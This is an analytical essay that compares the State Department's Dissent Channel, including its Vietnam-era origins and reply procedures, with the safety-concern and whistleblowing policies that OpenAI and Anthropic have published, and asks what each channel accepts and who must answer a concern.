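# Raising safety concerns inside AI companies compared with government dissent channels

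## The channels compared and how they came about

Some organisations have a written procedure for employees who think their employer is about to do something wrong or dangerous. The procedure names someone to tell and sometimes sets out what that person must do next. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which is for disagreements about foreign policy, dates from the early 1970s. AI companies adopted the idea about fifty years later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its procedure in October 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in December 2025.

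In both government and AI companies, an employee who thinks a decision is dangerous needs to know whom she can tell and what that person must do. A diplomat can write through the Dissent Channel to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's strategy office, handles the message and has two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. An engineer at OpenAI can take a safety concern to the Compliance team. Under the current edition of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts and works out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance then tells her that the review is over, but it doesn't have to answer her argument.

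Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five have some form of scaling policy, a set of written rules that tie the development and release of models to tests and safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A company's board of directors oversees the executives and can dismiss them, so it is the only recipient of safety concerns inside the company that can overrule the chief executive.

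Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Dissent is disagreement with a decision, whether or not anybody has broken a rule. If an engineer learns that her company skipped a test required by its scaling policy, she can report noncompliance. If the company ran every required test but she thinks the tests are too weak, she is dissenting, and a procedure for catching rule-breakers may not cover her concern.

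Most dissent never reaches a formal procedure. It goes through normal channels, meaning ordinary discussion with colleagues and managers, and every procedure compared here either directs people to those channels first or prefers that they start there. In September 2026, for example, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public over the dangers of AI, some staff at the leading AI companies urged their top executives to pause development, according to six people cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Others talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners. A request for a pause is dissent in the plainest sense because it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a rule.

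Company staff also work at will, the usual US arrangement under which an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that most OpenAI staff are on such terms and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company let them go.

### Cambodia, Nixon and the right to a dissenting statement

The Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War and, to a lesser extent, a management review. The State Department's normal channels were working badly. Harry Kopp, a former Foreign Service officer who has written several books on diplomacy, describes an embassy in Saigon where officers struggled to get pessimistic reports approved and superiors rewrote the ones that went out. The argument was that negative reports might leak to the press and opponents would use them against the policy. Kopp thinks this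 made the leaks worse, because journalists ended up with the candid version that Washington had refused. Officers also resigned, including 266 in 1968 alone, four-fifths of them junior, according to a retired colleague Kopp cites.

In April 1970, by Kopp's account, about 250 State Department employees, 50 of them Foreign Service officers, sent Secretary of State William Rogers a statement opposing the new US military campaign in Cambodia. President Richard Nixon's impulse was to "fire the sons of bitches". Berndt and Holzer add in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that somebody leaked the letter to the press while it was still circulating for signatures, and that Nixon phoned a senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers at once. The department resisted, and the signers kept their jobs.

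The two accounts disagree about the date. Berndt and Holzer put the letter in November 1970. Kopp's spring date looks right, since the invasion of Cambodia began at the end of April and he places the statement among the protests that swept the country in the weeks around it. (Sara Berndt is a historian at the State Department and Holly Holzer used to oversee the Dissent Channel there, so theirs is an insiders' account, and a fond one.)

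Kopp says the Cambodia statement led the department to set up the channel. Berndt and Holzer also credit a reform of the whole department that Under Secretary William Macomber had launched in January 1970, before the statement. Its thirteen task forces produced a 610-page volume with more than 500 recommendations, one of which was that officers should be free, as a general principle, to submit a dissenting statement. The letter and the leak presumably made that recommendation harder to ignore.

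The department issued the rule on 23 February 1971, in its Management Reform Bulletin No. 9. Officers who, after weighing all views, still could not agree with a report or recommendation were free to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The principle was generous, but the rule set out almost no procedure. Berndt and Holzer note that it did not settle who could dissent, to whom the dissent should go or how anyone should react to it. It also did not use the words "Dissent Channel".

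In April 1971, staff at the US consulate in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, sent a telegram protesting Washington's silence over the Pakistani army's killing of civilians there. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it. People usually call the telegram the first Dissent Channel message, although it predates the channel. The State Department issued its first instructions for submitting dissent in November 1971. After an argument over whether anyone had to reply, it formally created the channel on 8 April 1972 and put the Policy Planning Staff in charge.

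Kopp says the department meant the channel to keep dissent out of the newspapers. He quotes the historian Hannah Gurman, who argues that it let the department formally encourage dissent while reducing the threat it feared most, that officials would repudiate government policy in public. Kopp adds that the channel would not have contained the Cambodia statement that prompted its creation. He reads that statement as a political act produced by the national protests, whereas the channel suits someone who has lost an internal argument and wants a senior person to hear it again.

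### From exit agreements to published policies

The AI companies' policies also followed an embarrassment in the press, though of a different kind. According to the statement that accompanies its current policy, OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports at any hour, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). This was a month before the public learned what the company had been asking of departing employees.

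OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned (The Information, *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, stood to lose nearly $2 million. He refused to sign because the agreement would have bound him for life, and OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story. This account of his case comes from *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by campaigners for stronger laws. The Information confirms the outline and reports that OpenAI has since dropped the requirement. In June 2024, Kokotajlo also signed the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former AI company staff asked for safer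 ways to raise concerns.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI. According to Transformer, they complained that the company's non-disclosure agreements were so restrictive that staff appeared to need permission before taking a concern to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures.

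Three months later, OpenAI published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which lists four routes: a worker's manager, the human resources department, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline. Transformer questions how much of this was public relations, given the timing. That suspicion seems fair about the decision to publish, but less fair about the hotline, which was running before the dispute.

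For more than a year no other frontier company followed. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that advises AI company insiders, launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at an event on Capitol Hill. More than 35 signatories joined it, among them former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much outsiders can see:

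- Level 0: the company acknowledges that it has a policy.
- Level 1: anyone can read the policy, including who and what it covers, how reports travel and what protects the reporter.
- Level 2: the company also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, complaints of reprisal (adverse treatment for raising a concern) and what changed.

AIWI asks for Level 1 as a minimum, partly because people mostly raise concerns internally first. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of those who received its whistleblower awards had done so before going to the agency. That figure leaves out people whose employer fixed the problem and people who gave up, so it can't show how well internal reporting works, but it does show that staff use internal channels even in cases that later turn out to be serious. AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders at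 frontier companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their employer's system. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

California also expanded whistleblower protection for staff at frontier AI companies through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in late September 2025. According to the AI evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers areas including internal governance and incident reporting, and signatories have had to follow it since August 2025.

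Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it was the first frontier company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This is slightly generous, since SB 53 was less than three months old, but the duties that AIWI lists under the Act are owed to a company's own staff and directors (progress updates to the reporter, for example, and an annual notice of rights) and don't include publishing the policy. The larger reservation, reflected in AIWI's title, is that the published document deals with suspected breaches of the RSP, while other misconduct falls under policies that the company had not made public. Anthropic revised the document in February 2026.

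OpenAI's second edition is dated 12 January 2026 and runs to 13 pages. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the first edition, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts 8 of the group's 13 recommendations as wholly or partly met. It is hard to say how much AIWI influenced the changes, because OpenAI told the group that a revision was already under way. For a comparison with the Dissent Channel, the most important change is a new category, "AI Safety Concerns", which has its own review process. The 2024 edition mainly covered suspected violations of law or of the employee handbook.

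OpenAI's rules developed in nearly the reverse order of the State Department's, which began with a rule about disagreement. OpenAI began with contracts that seemed to stop people from talking to outsiders. It addressed this with a procedure for reporting misconduct, and only fifteen months later added a separate process for safety disagreements.

### Who has published what

Apart from AIWI's campaign, the main source on the companies' policies is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In late 2025 it asked the companies sixteen questions about whistleblowing, most of them multiple-choice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered. The Chinese company Z.ai declined, and the published answers include none from Meta.

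The first question is whether a policy exists and whether anyone can read it. OpenAI pointed to its published policy. Anthropic had a non-public policy and expected to share more soon, which it did within weeks. xAI also reported a non-public policy, which applies only to its own employees, according to its previous-round answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). Google ticked the box for a public policy but cited its general code of conduct and "several internal policies" on whistleblowing that it did not link.

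The survey also asked what the policies cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each said theirs cover breaches of the company's safety framework and credible safety concerns that may not break any specific policy. xAI selected only violations of law.

These are the companies' own descriptions of documents that outsiders mostly could not read, and they seem to have substantially affected the grades. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) ranks Google first with an average of 4.9, followed by OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7. Anthropic scored 0 for how accessible its policy was and 10 for the policy's information about reporting to outside bodies. Both scores can be right only if the grader took the company's description on trust. The top three are best treated as tied, and Google's place among them as unverified.

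| Company | Published | Internal only | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three-page policy (October 2024), replaced by a 13-page policy (12 January 2026) | Figures on use and outcomes | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the RSP (December 2025, revised February 2026) | Policies on other misconduct | February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; no whistleblowing policy, by AIWI's count | Several policies that cover whistleblowing, by Google's account | January 2026 |
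| Meta | Disputed: none by AIWI's count, but the Future of Life Institute scored its policy 8 for accessibility | Not known | January 2026 (AIWI); November 2025 (Future of Life Institute) |
| xAI | None, by AIWI's count | A policy for xAI employees | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not checked by AIWI or the Future of Life Institute | Not checked | None |

AIWI's count dates from January 2026, and Google, Meta or xAI may have published something since.

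Meta's accessibility score of 8, compared with 10 for OpenAI and 2 for Google, is hard to reconcile with its having published nothing. The most likely explanation is that AIWI and the Future of Life Institute used different standards. AIWI wants companies to publish the full policy, and in December 2025 it described Meta and three others as having published either nothing or fragments. The Future of Life Institute scored how easily the people a policy covers can access it, and fragments may have been enough for a high score.

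The Future of Life Institute's later assessment of Meta also shows that outsiders can learn little from a written policy alone. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, called the quality scores of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined them by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index did not name the case. The best-known candidate is that of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who published a book about the company. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting the book, and that when she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she sealed her lips and gestured to her host to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

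## Disagreeing with a decision and reporting a broken rule

A noncompliance report alleges that the organisation broke a law or one of its own written policies, so an investigator can in principle settle it by comparing what people did with what the text required. The person who reports it wants the organisation to correct the breach. A dissenter wants the organisation to reconsider a decision it was entitled to make. Looking up a policy can't show whether she is right, so somebody with authority has to weigh her argument.

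One event can prompt both a disagreement with a decision and a report of a broken rule. A researcher might report that her company skipped a required test and also argue that the test was too easy to be worth much. Anthropic's published procedure would cover only her report, while the Dissent Channel would cover only the argument if a diplomat had an equivalent complaint. OpenAI would accept both, though possibly through different processes.

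### What each channel accepts

The U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (2 FAM 070, April 1998 edition) limits the procedure to "dissenting or alternative views on substantive foreign policy matters". An officer can use it to propose an alternative without opposing current policy. Management and personnel problems qualify only if they bear significantly on policy. The department directs complaints about broken laws or regulations, mismanagement, fraud, waste and abuse to the Inspector General, whose office investigates wrongdoing inside the department. Disputes over whether a document should be secret have a separate procedure.

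The Policy Planning Staff may reject a message on the right subject if it doesn't meet the channel's other criteria. The channel is for views that an employee could not communicate fully and in time through regular means. She should make sure that her case is well argued and that no other route is open to her. If she is unsure, she can discuss it with the staff beforehand, in confidence.

Anthropic's published procedure covers only reports that the company has broken a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is about catastrophic risk, meaning the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves other harms to Anthropic's Usage Policy and related research, and leaves statutes such as California's SB 53 to separate compliance documents. An employee who believes Anthropic has broken SB 53 therefore isn't necessarily reporting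 a breach of the RSP.

OpenAI's January 2026 policy distinguishes misconduct from AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, regulation or OpenAI policy, or creates a workplace health and safety risk. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples in the policy include insufficient safeguards against known misuse, new model capabilities, biased outputs and features that could enable fraud. Most of these can occur without anyone breaking a rule.

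The boundary is hard to apply when someone has broken a safety rule. OpenAI lists intentional violations of its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI under Misconduct. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework under AI Safety Concerns, without mentioning intent. This suggests that a deliberate breach leads to a misconduct investigation and an accidental one to a safety review, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. But someone who finds a step missing often can't know whether a colleague left it out on purpose. OpenAI tells staff to report even if they aren't sure they saw misconduct, which helps the reporter but leaves Compliance to choose the category.

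OpenAI also tries to prevent some disagreement by asking employees who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". In the next paragraph, it encourages staff to raise any decision that worries them on grounds of safety or the company's mission. The two passages can conflict, because people can reason carefully and in good faith and still release something dangerous. The definition of an AI Safety Concern presumably prevails, since it depends on possible harm rather than on how well the decision-makers behaved.

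### Who may use each channel

The State Department's original 1971 rule left open who could dissent. By 1998 the dissent channel was open only to US citizens who were regular employees of the State Department, the Agency for International Development or two other foreign affairs agencies of the time, and to retired officers whom those agencies had rehired. The department bars contractors, other retirees and anyone who is not a US citizen, including foreign nationals on an embassy's staff, even those who know the country well.

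OpenAI's policy is open to far more people. It covers "Personnel", which means employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce (people who work there through another employer) and anyone else who provides services to the company. The one restriction on misconduct reports is that extended workers should go to their own employer first, unless an OpenAI employee is involved or there is an emergency.

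That definition doesn't include former employees, but OpenAI's appendix for the European Union extends the policy's protections, as far as EU law requires, to former staff, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders and several other groups. The appendix ties this to possible breaches of EU law, so it seems to do little for a former researcher who simply thinks a release is unwise. Outside the EU, the policy doesn't cover people who have already left the company, as Daniel Kokotajlo has.

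Anthropic promises its process to "staff" but doesn't define the word in the RSP. AIWI describes the procedure as open to individuals working for Anthropic, which seems to include contractors. For outsiders, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, bug bounties (payments for finding flaws) and an email address for users with safety problems. These are ways to report faults in the product and are separate from the process for reporting breaches of the company's scaling policy.

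The State Department's list of who can use its channel is shorter, probably because the department was deciding whose advice on foreign policy its most senior officials would have to read. A company that wants to hear about breaches has good reason to let almost anyone report them, since a contractor can spot a skipped test as well as an employee can. OpenAI applies its wide definition to disagreement as well, so its contractors, unlike the State Department's, can formally question decisions such as a release.

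### How noncompliance reporting grew up inside the RSP

Anthropic had a process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) well before outsiders could read the rules for that process. The company published the first RSP in September 2023. In 2024 it announced that it had recently adopted a policy under which employees could anonymously report concerns about the RSP's implementation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, quoted the announcement in a discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* and immediately asked for more information. One suggested that if Anthropic wouldn't publish the reporting policy, the company could show it to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion of it.

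The process was in the RSP itself by version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, if not earlier. In that version, Anthropic committed to a process through which staff could anonymously notify the RSO of any potential noncompliance. The commitment had expanded by *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic promised to write a policy that would protect reporters from reprisal and provide a way to take a report to the board if it concerned the RSO's own conduct. It also promised to investigate potential breaches and periodically release information about internal reports of them.

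In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic promised to establish pathways, separate from the noncompliance process, for staff to raise "any issues related to this policy", including the overall risk levels of its models. An employee could have used such a pathway to argue that a model was too dangerous even if the company had followed every rule. This was the closest Anthropic came in the RSP to promising a dissent procedure, but it gave no details of how the pathways would work.

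The procedure became public in December 2025. According to the RSP's web page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic released a revised edition internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels, aligned the procedure with version 3.0 of the RSP and let employees make informal inquiries about potential violations. An informal inquiry should help someone who isn't sure whether a rule covers what she saw, but it still has to be about a potential violation.

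Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, improved the reporting process but reduced Anthropic's commitments around it. Staff may now report by name or anonymously, and can choose between recipients. Anthropic no longer commits to periodically releasing information about internal reports, though it "may" give public notice of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Version 3.0 also drops the footnote about overall risk levels without replacing it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, has the same noncompliance clause word for word.

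The pathways for broader concerns may exist without appearing in the RSP, as Anthropic's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest. If so, they are in documents that outsiders can't check.

### Four test cases

Four situations show where the channels differ. The State Department doesn't release AI models, so its column uses the nearest equivalent in foreign policy.

| Situation | Dissent Channel | Anthropic's RSP procedure | OpenAI's policy |
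|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation skips a required evaluation | No; the Inspector General | Yes, if the RSP required it | Yes; Misconduct if deliberate, otherwise an AI Safety Concern |
| A release meets every rule, but a researcher thinks the safeguards too weak | Yes | No | Yes; an AI Safety Concern |
| The organisation rewrites its policy to drop a promise | Yes, if the promise concerns foreign policy | Only if it skipped the steps for changing the RSP | Probably; an AI Safety Concern |
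| A manager harasses a colleague | No | No, unless it is reprisal for an RSP report | Yes; Misconduct |

If an official approves an arms sale without a review that the regulations require, that is a matter for the Inspector General. An officer who reports the missing review and also thinks the sale is a bad idea can make a second submission about the sale through the Dissent Channel.

At Anthropic, it used to be easy to check whether a testing deadline had been missed. Under version 2.2 of its RSP, a model needed a comprehensive assessment once it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, and one trigger was six months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit then in force. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing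 out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. It attributes the findings to its own review and mentions no staff report.

Other early rules were much harder to check. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, disagreed about what one evaluation rule in version 1.0 had required. The rule set a threshold of 50% success on "the tasks" listed in an appendix, but one participant found that the appendix described how Anthropic would design the tasks, with advice from an outside evaluation group. An employee who thought the company had run the wrong tests would have had no settled list to compare them with.

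Version 3.0 moves in that direction again. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. It committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, documenting the evaluations for each model in scope and putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. An employee could report a breach if Anthropic left a model out of the report, but if it tested the model thinly, she would have to argue about what counts as significant effort. The RSO can make judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

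A researcher who reports that safeguards meet the rules but look too weak is expressing dissent, which is what the Dissent Channel is for. OpenAI accepts such reports too, since it lists inadequate mitigations as an example of an AI Safety Concern. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, in which case it has reviewed the concern but the researcher hasn't changed anything.

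Anthropic's noncompliance procedure does not help her. Version 3.0 gives internal critics some part in the process, but the company chooses who takes part. Separate reviewers comment on each draft Risk Report, and their comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, and later to the board. Other staff with regular clearance can read the final report and object through normal channels.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a promise made in version 2.2. Under version 2.2, if a model needed a higher level of safeguards than Anthropic had implemented, Anthropic promised to pause the training of comparable or more capable models until the required security was in place. Version 3.0 replaced this pledge with narrower ones. Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it holds a significant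 lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an accompanying post. Tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and it thought some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. An employee could accept these reasons and still think the company should have kept the pledge. Could she report the change as noncompliance?

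Removing the pledge almost certainly didn't break the RSP's rules. Under its amendment procedure, the chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. A rewrite that follows those steps complies with the policy, whatever it removes. An employee might have reported a technical breach of version 2.2, which required Anthropic to record any differences from the previous text in a change log. The log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to the post for a summary. But a fuller log would resolve that complaint without restoring the pledge.

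An OpenAI employee would have a better chance if her company weakened the Preparedness Framework. She could describe the change as a possible source of harm or as a threat to the company's mission, since OpenAI invites staff to raise both. A diplomat could certainly object if the United States abandoned a foreign policy commitment. She would have more trouble if the State Department rewrote an internal rule, even 2 FAM 070 itself. That looks like a management issue, so she would first have to show that the change significantly affected policy.

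**Harassment.** OpenAI lists bullying, harassment and discrimination under Misconduct, but excludes interpersonal friction that breaks no law or policy. The State Department excludes such complaints from the Dissent Channel as personnel matters and directs employees to the Inspector General if someone has broken a law or regulation. Anthropic's RSP does not cover these complaints, so an employee would need to use another company policy. Anthropic lists a broader whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for employees among its voluntary commitments.

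The answer at Anthropic changes if the manager is punishing the colleague for reporting a breach of the RSP. Anthropic promises in the RSP to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches, so the harassment would itself be noncompliance. Similarly, the State Department's Inspector General investigates retaliation against people who use the Dissent Channel.

### What remains to report when a policy promises less

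Because the RSP sets the scope of Anthropic's procedure, when a promise is removed from the RSP, employees can no longer report a breach of it. For example, version 2.2 required a model that could dramatically speed up AI research to have at least a standard of security meant to stop foreign states from stealing it. An engineer who saw Anthropic train past that level of capability with weaker security could have reported a breach. Version 3.0 recommends security of roughly that strength to the whole industry, but Anthropic expressly declined to commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and publish what it finds. Unless one of the conditional pledges to delay applied, an engineer who objected to the same weak security would now be disagreeing with a decision.

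The conditional pledges are also difficult to enforce through reports. To show that Anthropic should have delayed because it was in the lead, an employee would need evidence about unreleased models at other companies, and Anthropic could answer that it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In later versions, the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and, in the words of version 3.4, would "strongly consider" doing so. That promise may greatly affect how executives think, but it gives an employee very little to check.

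Under version 3.0, Anthropic can acknowledge a serious danger and proceed without breaking the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observes that Risk Reports let the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. If that decision rests partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. An employee could report a failure to get that approval, but not the decision to proceed itself.

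The loss is somewhat smaller than it may seem, because the old pledge had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The new version also contains firm commitments. Anthropic must maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, so an employee who found that somebody had weakened them could report a breach. Some of the newer duties are also easy to verify, such as issuing a Risk Report within six months and getting the board's approval for a decision.

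Defenders of a narrow channel can argue that a clear rule protects the reporter as well as the company, because she can prove her case from documents without anyone having to agree with her about the future of AI. If the same procedure took every worry about risk, investigators would spend their time on arguments they couldn't resolve, and a report of a plain breach might look like one more opinion. On this view, disagreement belongs in normal channels, where the people involved understand the technical details. OpenAI gives much the same reason for preferring ordinary discussion of safety concerns, which it describes as "a high context endeavor".

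The point about proof is sound, and the old argument over "the tasks" shows how a vague rule can hinder a legitimate report. The point about normal channels depends on those channels working. The U.S. Department of State wrote its rule for cases when they don't, and its example is a disagreement inside the organisation that has kept a view from being reported at all. The officers in Saigon who couldn't get their pessimistic cables approved were in roughly that position.

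Clear rules also don't help when the organisation can change them before they bind. Anthropic explained that it chose to restructure the RSP before its models reached the higher capability levels, where the old requirements might have been impossible to meet. That was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, and it gave the public notice. But because the change came first, no employee could ever prove a breach of the general pause pledge at those levels. Anyone at Anthropic who thought the pledge worth keeping was disagreeing with the board from the start, and the published reporting procedure did not cover such disagreements.

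## Who must read a concern and who must answer it

Once an organisation has accepted a concern, it can owe the author up to four things: delivery to particular leaders, acknowledgement that the message arrived, an answer to its argument, and action on the problem. Phrases like "senior review" can obscure the differences between them. The U.S. Department of State promises dissenters "serious, high-level review and response", which covers delivery and an answer but not action.

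The difference matters to an employee deciding whether to write. Someone may acknowledge a concern after reading only the subject line, and a full and careful answer may still leave the decision unchanged.

### How the duty to reply began

The State Department didn't at first think it owed dissenters an answer. Its first instructions for submitting dissent, cable No. 201473 of 4 November 1971, stressed that dissent should stay "in-house", at least initially. The Open Forum was a volunteer association of younger officers that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had formalised in 1967 to bring new or alternative views into policy debates. According to Berndt and Holzer, its chair objected that the instructions did not require the department to act on what it received.

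The Open Forum asked the department to put one office in charge of passing each dissent to a small group of senior officials and responding to its recommendations. In April 1972 the department agreed and gave the job to the Policy Planning Staff. To "act" on a dissent here meant only that some office had to take responsibility for the message and deal with it, and that office could recommend that nothing change.

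The objection was shrewd, because the November instructions allowed the department to file an officer's dissent without answering it. The department wanted to keep dissent internal, and the Open Forum got it to accept that someone inside would have to respond. This added little work, since only five messages reached the Policy Planning Staff in 1971 and 1972 combined.

### What happens to a Dissent Channel message

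Under the 1998 edition of 2 FAM 070, an officer at an embassy writes a telegram to the director of Policy Planning with the words "Dissent Channel:" in the subject line. Without those words, the telegram may arrive late or go to the wrong people. She needs nobody's clearance. If she gives the message to her ambassador to send, he or a deputy must authorise it promptly, but authorising it doesn't mean that he agrees with it. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2011), no supervisor, including an ambassador, can stop or alter a message.

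Under the U.S. Department of State rule, the Policy Planning Staff must immediately send copies to five people:

- the Secretary of State
- the Deputy Secretary
- the Under Secretary for Political Affairs
- the Executive Secretary
- the chair of the Open Forum

If the author works for another agency that shares the channel, such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the head of that agency gets a copy too. The director of Policy Planning may also share the message with other senior officials, to inform them or to get their help with the reply, but must consider the author's wishes.

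An acknowledgement is due within two working days, with no qualifier, but a substantive reply is only "normally" due in 30 to 60 working days (roughly six weeks to three months). "Normally" allows for delay, and because the deadline is a range instead of a date, it is hard to say when a reply is late.

The chair of the Open Forum must clear the reply before it goes out. The chair monitors whether the department is following the spirit as well as the letter of the rules, and so could in principle hold up a reply that dodged the dissenter's argument. The chair doesn't decide whether the dissenter is right, but the role gives the Open Forum, which asked for replies in 1971, a say in every one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives anyone a comparable role.

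The Policy Planning Staff can ask other senior officials to help draft the answer, and those who know most about an arms sale may well be the ones who approved it. This is the weak point of the process, but some reliance on those officials is unavoidable, because a reply written without them could easily get the facts wrong.

The department also protects the delivery of a message better than the reply to it. An author who believes somebody deliberately delayed or blocked her message can complain to the Inspector General. The listed grounds for complaint don't include late or empty replies, although the Inspector General also has a general power to investigate "improprieties" in the use of the channel, which might cover these.

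No rule can make a Secretary of State read dissent messages. The best evidence that some Secretaries have read them is that there are so few. Berndt and Holzer give an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. Antony Blinken, then Secretary, said in October 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent. This is his own account, but if messages arrived at close to the earlier rate, he could have done it in an hour or two a month.

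There is also evidence that dissenters received answers. The department declassified many of the older messages in 2018, along with responses to them, and Berndt and Holzer report that Secretaries have invited some dissenters to meet them. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files but do not say how many received a reply or how long replies took. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the department meets its 60-day limit in practice.

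An author can't easily prove that her message reached the Secretary either. The acknowledgement she receives comes from the director of Policy Planning, and the rules forbid sharing a message's contents outside the official distribution. If a Secretary publicly denied that the message existed, the author would have to give up her confidentiality to contradict him, and perhaps risk discipline for disclosing the message. The guarantee of delivery therefore depends heavily on the honesty of the people who receive the copies.

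### Are the 1998 rules still in force?

The main clauses remained in place until at least April 2017, when the Congressional Research Service described the same two time limits and the same clearance by the Open Forum. A few months earlier, the Foreign Service Journal (2016) had reprinted the opening of the rule, which begins with the same words as the 1998 text. The Congressional Research Service doesn't list the Executive Secretary among the recipients. The rule may have changed, or the summary may just be shorter. The Service also reports that an author can ask the Policy Planning Staff to limit or widen the distribution, which is slightly stronger than the 1998 instruction to take the author's wishes into account.

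In 2024, Berndt and Holzer wrote that the Policy Planning Staff still ran the channel. It is less clear who has run it since then. The State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), a chapter of the Foreign Affairs Manual, sets out the responsibilities of the offices around the Secretary. In the edition of 8 April 2025, the entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum each contain only a one-sentence note that the section is under review.

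The department seems to be rewriting the whole chapter. The same note replaces the entries for the Secretary's own responsibilities, the Secretary's chief of staff and the round-the-clock Operations Center, so it doesn't show that the department has closed either office or singled out the Dissent Channel.

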